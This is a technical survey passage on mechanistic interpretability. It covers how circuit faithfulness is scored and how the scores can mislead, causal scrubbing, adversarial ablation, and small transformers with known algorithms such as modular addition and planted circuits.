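Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Circuits built from neurons need no error nodes and no additional training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 AI chip. Using neurons saves even more computation in a study of training, like the one on the agreement circuit in Pythia, because researchers would otherwise have to train separate features for each saved copy of the model.

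Neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits on the agreement benchmark, which removes one reason for using features. The main reason remains, because even a small circuit can consist of units that are hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues found that their features scored substantially better than neurons on two automatic measures of interpretability, in a comparison that set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this is not a fair test of neurons for circuit tracing, and that nobody had run the same gradient-based tracing on the full set of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues do expect graphs of raw neurons to yield "plenty of interesting insights".

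The choice between neurons and features therefore depends on what the chain is for. Using neurons to find which parts of the original model produce an answer avoids the doubt about whether a stand-in works the same way. Features have a better record so far for reading the steps in words, though they leave gaps wherever the errors are large. A third approach is to train the model itself with very few connections, so that its own neurons are easier to follow. Frozen attention is a problem for both neurons and features, and work on explaining it has so far used features. Arora and colleagues suggest adding the reasons for attention to ADAG's profiles, but they have not yet studied those reasons for MLP neurons.

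## How a circuit's faithfulness is scored, and how the score can mislead

Whether a circuit consists of neurons or features, researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The score can change depending on which parts they ablate, what they replace those parts with and which prompts they use.

### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured how much such decisions matter. Zhang and Nanda had already compared some of the options for activation patching, and Miller's team tested a larger set. The seven earlier circuit studies they compared each used a different procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole nodes, single edges or entire paths, and in whether the replacement activations were averages or came from another prompt.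 Some also ablated a head at every token position except those where the circuit needs it.

Miller's team then rescored the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87 percent of the logit difference in the original test. Wang and colleagues had described this circuit as a set of edges but tested it by mean-ablating nodes. When Miller's team ablated edges instead, the scores were much higher. In the version of the test that best fits the original claim, which ablates edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 percent. This means that the logit difference in favour of the right name was typically larger in the circuit than in the full model. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

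The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations, and it was higher for sentences that mention the wrong name first. It also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2/2.05$, or 98 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 percent, which average 538 percent. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, which gives lower scores on their data.

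The indirect-object circuit's scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### The ablation helps define the task

Some of these differences arise because the ablations test different claims. GPT-2 small has to predict that the next word is a name before it can predict whether that name is "Mary" or "John". Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves what those sentences share, including the signal that a name comes next. Zero ablation destroys that signal, so the circuit has to include the units that produce it.

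Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Conmy and colleagues had got a poor result on such models with corrupted activations because they compared circuits found by resample ablation with an answer that assumed zero ablation. When the answer assumed the same ablation as the search, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

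The accuracy of a failing circuit also depends on the replacement value. In one task, Pythia-2.8B has to name an athlete's sport from three possible answers. If every unit is set to its average activation, the model is right about a third of the time, which is chance. It is never right when every unit is set to its activation on a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those activations favor the other sport.

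### A perfect score and a poor one

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that reports several scores for each circuit. One score, which the paper calls patching, uses resample ablation, in which everything outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt. Another score usually replaces those values with zeros.

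One experiment used EAP-IG to find a circuit for the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, scoring individual units instead of whole heads and layers. The circuit kept 825,754 of 1,179,648 units, and its faithfulness was 1.00 under patching but only 0.24 under zero ablation. The experiment fixed the share of units to keep at 70 percent in advance, so it doesn't show how small a circuit could be. Only 131,072 of the 1,179,648 units are MLP neurons, and the rest are single coordinates of the attention heads' outputs.

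With so many units intact, a perfect patching score is weak evidence that the search found the right ones. The low score under zero ablation doesn't prove that the search failed, because setting 353,894 units to zero removes information that every sentence in the task shares and may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A circuit that plain EAP found in the same model scored 0.89 under patching and −0.35 under zero ablation, where the negative score means that the isolated circuit made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one.

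The two scores can also rank search methods in opposite orders. The table shows results for GPT-2 small on the same task. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG whose path between the two prompts adapts to the model, and CD-T tracks each unit's contribution forward through the model without gradients. The last column shows how many of each method's 15 highest-ranked units are known heads.

| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Known heads found |
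|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T has the best score under zero ablation, but its top 15 components include 12 MLP layers and none of the known heads. Two circuits can therefore both score well yet suggest quite different accounts of how the model does the task.

Patching and zero ablation scores differed most for a safety behaviour. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests that scored 0.85 under patching but −2.61 under zero ablation. The second score was negative because the truncated model leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones. Most of their experiments used a single random seed, so the exact values may not hold in general.

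### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

A circuit's score measures its performance on one set of prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts don't all depend on the same mechanism. They first mixed addition prompts with entity binding prompts, which list several objects and the box each one is in, and require the model to name the object in a particular box. They used EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the top 5 percent of edges as the circuit.

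| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the two separate circuits can do the other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does both. Of its edges, 15 percent are shared with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the entity-binding circuit, 28 percent with both and 2 percent with neither. It is mostly a combination of two circuits, but its high scores don't show this.

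The same thing could happen within a task if the model handles some examples differently from others. To test this, Rai's team wrote 32 variants of four tasks: entity binding, addition, the indirect-object task and completing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the complexity, grammar or subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it.

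They then tested each circuit on related variants. If $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test set $D$, the loss in moving from variant $i$ to variant $j$ is

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

This compares $i$'s circuit with $j$'s own circuit on the same test prompts. The researchers redrew the test prompts many times to estimate how much the scores vary by chance, and counted a failure only if the loss was larger than this variation.

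In tests of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one of the two circuits did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth item.

The 7 pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's variant are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. For instance, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work on sums of three. By contrast, all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants worked in both directions. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B also generalized only partly. It worked on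 several sentence types but lost much of its effect after an adverb.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues record which edges matter for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar records and find a separate circuit for each cluster. The clustering cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. Within tasks, it largely separated the variants in the 7 clearest pairs. For the other pairs of variants, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts, so the method suggests possible differences but doesn't establish them.

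### Comparing a score with chance

Statistical tests ask whether a circuit's score could have arisen by luck. One simple test compares it with random circuits of the same size:

$$z = \frac{\text{circuit's score} - \text{average score of random circuits}}{\text{standard deviation of random circuits' scores}}$$

If the circuit has a logit difference of 3.3 and random circuits average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then $z = 9$, and the circuit's score is very unlikely to be due to luck. But the test is easy to pass, because a circuit with a few important units may beat a random selection even if most of the circuit is wrong.

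Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used random circuits and other controls to study a more complex behaviour: predicting a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" but a thing or an event after "The bridge was flooded by the". In each of four models, they chose the smallest circuit that reached 85 percent faithfulness. That circuit contained 1.74 percent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and roughly 7 to 13 percent in the other models. Random circuits of the same size restored almost none of the behaviour, and repeating the search on different samples of prompts gave nearly the same circuits.

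The circuits passed these tests but worked only partly on related tasks about living and non-living things. Repeated samples from one dataset share its limitations, so a circuit can be stable across them and still be specific to that dataset. The researchers had also kept only the prompts that the model handled correctly, about half of them, so the circuits may explain little of what the model does on the rest.

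### Contributions that cancel

A circuit can get a perfect score despite a large error, even when every prompt uses the same mechanism. Suppose three nodes contribute +4, +6 and −6 to the logit difference on every test prompt, and ablating a node sets its contribution to 0. The full model's logit difference is $4 + 6 - 6 = 4$. A circuit with only the first node also gives 4, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating that node instead leaves $6 - 6 = 0$, so the circuit's completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect, although the circuit omits the two largest contributions.

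Suppose the third node is inactive on a new prompt. The model outputs 10, but the circuit still outputs 4. If the third node always cancels the second, as a clearing neuron might, the circuit predicts the output correctly but gives an incomplete account of how the model produces it. If the third node is sometimes inactive, the circuit also makes wrong predictions, which testing on the original prompts did not reveal.

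Removing the nodes separately would reveal the problem. Without the third node, the model gives 10 and the circuit still gives 4. The harder completeness test of Wang and colleagues would find this gap of 6, because it removes the same group of nodes from both the model and the circuit. But a real model has far too many groups of nodes to test them all.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers which inputs a circuit must contain to be as faithful as possible. One input is enough if a unit responds when either of two inputs is active, but the circuit must include both if the unit needs both or adds them together. The argument for addition assumes that the second input increases the effect. In the example with three nodes, including the second node raises the circuit's output from 4 to 10 and makes the circuit less faithful.

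The score can exceed 1 when the contributions don't cancel exactly, because a circuit that omits parts that make the right answer less likely may outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. As the Gemma circuits grew, their scores approached 1 slowly and sometimes moved away from it, so a score near 1 at one size could be partly accidental.

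### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which parts matter but not whether a researcher has described them correctly. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tests both. The researcher first states exactly what each part of a circuit represents. The method then replaces every activation with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the description is correct.

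Suppose a network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that unit $A$ checks whether the first number is above 3, unit $B$ checks whether the second is above 3, and unit $D$ combines the two with "or". Under this hypothesis, the third number doesn't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, we can run the network on (5, 6, 7) using $A$'s activation from (8, 0, 4). We can't do the same for $B$, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. Anything that depends only on the third number can come from any input.

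The algorithm applies this rule backwards from the output:

1. Choose an input at random as the reference.
2. For each important unit that feeds the output, choose a random input on which the unit should have the same meaning as on the reference.
3. Repeat this for the units that feed each of those, using the newly chosen input as the reference.
4. For the unimportant units that feed a given unit, take their activations from a single random input.
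5. Run the network with all these replacements and measure how well it still performs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later simplified causal scrubbing into the path test described earlier, which doesn't require an interpretation of each unit. Causal scrubbing is stricter because a correct list of units can fail if the units are described wrongly.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that there are as many opening as closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Performance was scored from 0 percent for shuffled answers to 100 percent for the original network. The hypothesis recovered 88 percent when it described the first two heads in detail, 84 percent when it described the third in detail,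 and 72 percent when it described all three in detail. More detail allows more replacements, and the most detailed version combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The simple account described earlier recovered only 35 percent of the performance. The researchers then revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads as special cases. The revised account recovered 86 percent, so the test helped them improve the explanation as well as reject the first version.

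A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't determine which one a unit detects. It can also miss contributions that cancel. In the example with +4, +6 and −6, the second and third nodes both feed the output and count as unimportant, so step 4 takes their activations from the same input, and they still cancel whenever both are active on that input. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as a realistic case of how ignoring parts that suppress an answer can make an incomplete explanation look complete.

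### Random and adversarial ablation

One way to expose cancelling parts is to ablate each of them by a different amount. This idea comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces and asks which pieces each input needs. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a piece is unimportant for an input if we can ablate it by any amount without changing the output. Each piece $c$ gets an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the piece by

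$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and fully removed, and one with an importance of 0.6 always keeps at least 60 percent of its strength. Training looks for importances that keep the output the same for all values of $r_c$.

If we apply this to the three nodes and treat the second and third as unimportant, the output is

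$$4 + 6r_2 - 6r_3$$

With $r_2 = 0.8$ and $r_3 = 0.3$, this is 7 instead of 4. The average over many random draws is still 4, so we need to measure the error on each draw separately. The typical error is about 2.4, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

An adversarial test searches for the most damaging values instead of drawing them at random. Here it would find $r_2 = 1$ and $r_3 = 0$, giving 10, or the reverse, giving −2. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses such a search to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters into pieces. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, so researchers still have to group the pieces into larger mechanisms. The paper describes its search as relatively primitive, so a stronger one might find failures it misses.

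### Can a test be too strict?

An adversary can also combine many effects that are individually negligible. For example, a model might have 1,000 unimportant pieces, half of which add 0.01 to the logit difference and half of which subtract 0.01. Together they contribute nothing, and scaling them at random usually changes the output by only about 0.1. But an adversary can remove only the negative pieces, which raises the logit difference by 5. An explanation that leaves out all 1,000 pieces would then fail badly, even if no real text produces such a combination.

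*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* responds to this objection by arguing that the supposedly inactive parts are somewhat involved in computing the output. That is true of the pieces in the example, since each one changes the logit difference. Whether an explanation should include them depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict the model's answers to ordinary prompts can leave them out, but someone who plans to remove parts of the model needs to include them, because the removal might upset the balance.

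Causal scrubbing has met a similar objection. A reader who otherwise welcomed the method worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a circuit. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, one of the method's developers argued that explanations score badly because they really are unimpressive. The same developer had earlier admitted to being unsure whether a score of 20 or 50 percent means that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but lacks many small details.

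The developer proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Seth and colleagues tested circuits in this way, using them to decide which parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove. They compared ten ways of ranking the parts, some based on circuits and some not, and removed 30 percent of the model each time. On one question-answering task, the rankings with higher patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). In a separate experiment that stored most of the weights at lower precision, patching scores did not predict the remaining accuracy, but zero-ablation scores did (0.73). The first correlation comes from only ten rankings and the second from only nine.

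## Small transformers whose algorithm is known

When researchers trace a circuit in a language model, they have no known right answer to compare it with. They can test small transformers more strictly, either by running the network on every possible input or by building a known algorithm into it and checking whether a tracing method finds it.

### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer that adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 113. Counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and no normalisation. It reads $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

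An ordinary clock adds modulo 12. Each hour is 30°, so 8 o'clock is at 240°. Another 5 hours add 150°, which gives 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network also adds angles, but it represents each one by its cosine and sine. It turns the number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. To get the angle of the sum, it has to multiply. If we write $\theta_a$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\theta_b$ for $w_k b$, the rules are

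$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The attention and MLP layers compute these products together. A head can multiply because the share of attention that goes to $a$ also depends on $b$, and this share scales whatever the head copies from $a$. The output weights then compare the sum with each possible answer $c$:

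$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed for each possible answer $c$, so the network can store them in its weights. The result is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At $k = 14$, the right answer scores 1 and a number 8 away from it scores 0.998, because eight steps make 112/113 of a full turn. The network therefore adds the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number 8 away from it would score only about 1.4.

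### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the weights. The matrix that turns numbers into vectors has noticeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network significantly use five of them. The virtual weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 answers are almost exactly a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 percent of the overall magnitude of these weights.

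For each of the ten patterns, the model computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the account is right, this sum should be proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. These formulas explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance in the sums. For the cosine at frequency 14, for example, the sum was about $44.6\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - 43.6\sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$. The two coefficients are nearly equal in size, as the identity requires. Most single neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of the sines and cosines of one frequency and their products explained over 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's activation.

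The researchers then changed the activations and measured the loss, where lower is better:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ parts of the activations | 0.00000006 |
| Remove the ten directions that the output reads | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network fails completely without the ten directions. With only the parts that the algorithm needs, it does slightly better than the full network. This is strong evidence that the algorithm produces the right answers, but it also means that the account omits something that slightly affects the outputs.

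The account also helped explain how the network learned. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump called grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, before the jump. Accuracy rose only afterwards, when the network lost the answers it had memorised.

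*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, such as combining permutations. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) found that a small set of frequencies also appears in recurrent networks, which have no attention layers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies why training settles on particular frequencies and attributes this to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random initial weights give some parts of the network a head start.

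### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally, also placed the numbers on circles and added correctly, but by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

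The Pizza network takes the average of the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On the ordinary clock, 8 and 5 are at 240° and 150°, and their average is at 195°, inside the circle. The MLP layer doubles this angle to 390°, which is 1 o'clock. The logit for an answer $c$ is then

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

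The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, and it doesn't occur in the Clock. For 8 and 5, this distance is 0.71. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre. All the logits are then 0, and the circle gives no information about the answer.

Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart by removing all but one circle from the fixed-attention network and comparing its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The network got 32.8 percent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with its three main circles. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

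Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between fixed and ordinary. Networks with weak attention used the Pizza and those with strong attention used the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. Many networks, however, arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' criterion for circles, as did only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. They left a detailed analysis of the other networks to later work.

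We can't assume that a circuit found in one network also exists in another, even if both have learned the same task from the same data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks' different solutions to modular addition share an algorithm at a more abstract level. If so, whether two networks compute a sum in the same way depends on how detailed our description of the computation is.

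### How the neurons share the work

Neither study explained how a layer of ReLU neurons doubles an angle, though Zhong and colleagues had run every input and confirmed that it does. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in a Pizza network with 512 neurons.

Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase $\varphi$, an angle that determines which inputs activate it. The neuron also adds a wave to the logits, and the phase of that wave is almost exactly $2\varphi$. In the following formula, angles are in radians, $k$ includes the factor $2\pi/59$, and the scaling factor is left out. The sum over the neurons then approximates an integral:

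$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

A clock with twelve neurons whose phases are 30° apart shows how this works. For 8 + 5, six of the neurons are inactive. The others have these activations, again without the scaling factor:

| Phase | Activation | Answer with the largest increase |
|---|---|---|
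| 90° | 0.26 | 6 |
| 120° | 0.71 | 4 |
| 150° | 0.97 | 2 |
| 180° | 0.97 | 12 |
| 210° | 0.71 | 10 |
| 240° | 0.26 | 8 |

None of the neurons favours 1 o'clock, but when we add their waves, 1 o'clock gets the highest logit, 1.22, compared with 1.06 for 12 and 2 o'clock. Each neuron favours the same answer on every input, as in GPT-2's greater-than circuit, and only its activation changes. Even a perfect description of each neuron would leave out how they produce the sum. Multiplying 1.22 by the spacing between the phases gives 0.64, about 4 percent below the exact value of 2/3.

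In the real network, the error was 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues tested this explanation on 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In 78 of these 100, the output phase was close to twice the input phase at every important frequency. The mechanism is therefore common but not universal, even among networks with the same design.

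When Yip and colleagues compared both formulas with the complete logits of this supposed Pizza network, the Clock formula unexpectedly fitted better ($R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.86). This was because most neurons also have a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency. It raises the right answer's logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but considered them unimportant, because the network's main circles gave 99.7 percent accuracy without them. Both findings can be true, because a contribution can change the logits a lot without changing which answer has the highest one.

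### Planted circuits

Researchers had to discover the algorithm for modular addition, so it can't serve as a fully independent answer key. *Tracr*, a compiler from Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known from the start. It can compile the program mentioned earlier, which calculates the proportion of "x" characters so far. For the text "xacx", an MLP layer marks the characters 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

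The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. Most weights are zero and nothing is in superposition, so a tracing method might succeed on these models but fail on a trained network. To make the models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition.

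Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a particular head or MLP layer and trained the transformer to meet three conditions:

1. It gives the right output.
2. If a part of the circuit takes its activation from another input, the output changes as it would in the original program.
3. If a part outside the circuit takes its activation from another input, the output stays the same.

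An earlier method used only the first two conditions, and parts outside the circuit still affected the output. The collection has 86 transformers, including one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Their weights are much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights are.

On the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues measured how well five search methods ranked the circuit's true edges above the others. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time by patching, did significantly better than plain edge attribution patching (EAP). It also beat two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts it can remove. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly in this test, which supports the use of integrated gradients.

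The poor result for plain EAP is harder to interpret because the gradients in these models were very small, possibly as a result of training them until they met the conditions perfectly. EAP may therefore do better on ordinary networks, as it did in the comparison by Syed and colleagues, although the hand-found circuits they used as the standard may be wrong or incomplete.

Even a planted circuit isn't known with complete certainty. When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation, parts outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, though zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. The benchmark provides little evidence about neuron chains, because its smallest units are attention heads and whole MLP layers.

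### Explanations as proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy is 99.92 percent.

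The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copies what it attends to. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts about 53 percent of its attention on 50 and the rest on the three 49s.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. With an explanation, one can calculate a guarantee from the weights in far fewer steps:

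| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use what is known about attention to smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts of the network barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof works because the network must be right on any input if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of calculation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy because it uses a better explanation, which includes an additional fact about the network.

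A poor explanation may produce a weaker guarantee, or none at all, but it can't make the guarantee false. Causal scrubbing uses random replacements, whereas a proof has to cover the worst case for the unexplained parts, so contributions that happen to cancel can't make a wrong explanation look good.

The same strictness makes unexplained noise the main difficulty. The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and a single pattern describes this product well. Describing each matrix by its own simple pattern would save calculation, but it leaves a small error in each one. Unless we know how these errors combine, the proof has to assume the worst combination. If an error of 0.01 could grow tenfold at each of three later steps, the proof must allow for an error of 10, even if the real one stays near 0.01. In the experiment, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger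 than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. That would weaken the protection against wrong explanations, which is the method's main advantage over ablation scores.

Yip and colleagues faced the same problem with MLP neurons. Without running every input, they could prove only that the neurons' combined error was at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 percent, so the bound was ten or more times too high, although the mechanism was well understood. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations in general, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. It also lists later applications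 by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

### Several explanations for one network

If a network is small enough, one can list every possible circuit and count how many pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

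Many different circuits in this one network gave the right output on every input. There were also several valid ways to interpret a given circuit's neurons as logical steps. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we count only activations above 1.5, it computes "and".

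Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also gave no unique answer. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping intermediate values between inputs, both in the algorithm and in the matching neurons. Both algorithms correctly predicted the network's output after every swap, and each matched several sets of neurons.

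One reply is that the circuit test was too easy, because it required only that a circuit reproduce the outputs. Two groups of neurons that can each compute XOR would both pass, but both would fail a test for completeness. Requiring completeness as well would reduce the number of valid circuits, but it wouldn't settle whether a neuron computes "or" or "and".

Méloux and colleagues offer other replies. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, and could accept any that works. Someone who wants to understand it could require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Philosophers of science also accept that different explanations can coexist if they serve different purposes, but the competing explanations here had the same purpose and level of detail.

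XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where two explanations could make different predictions. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart because the logits depend on the inputs in different ways. In larger networks, more inputs and more detailed measurements should rule out some explanations. But larger networks contain far more candidate circuits, so it is unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with size.

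### From small networks to language models

Researchers cannot check every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, so they always test a circuit on a tiny sample. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their analysis took much manual work, even though their network had only one task and one circuit.

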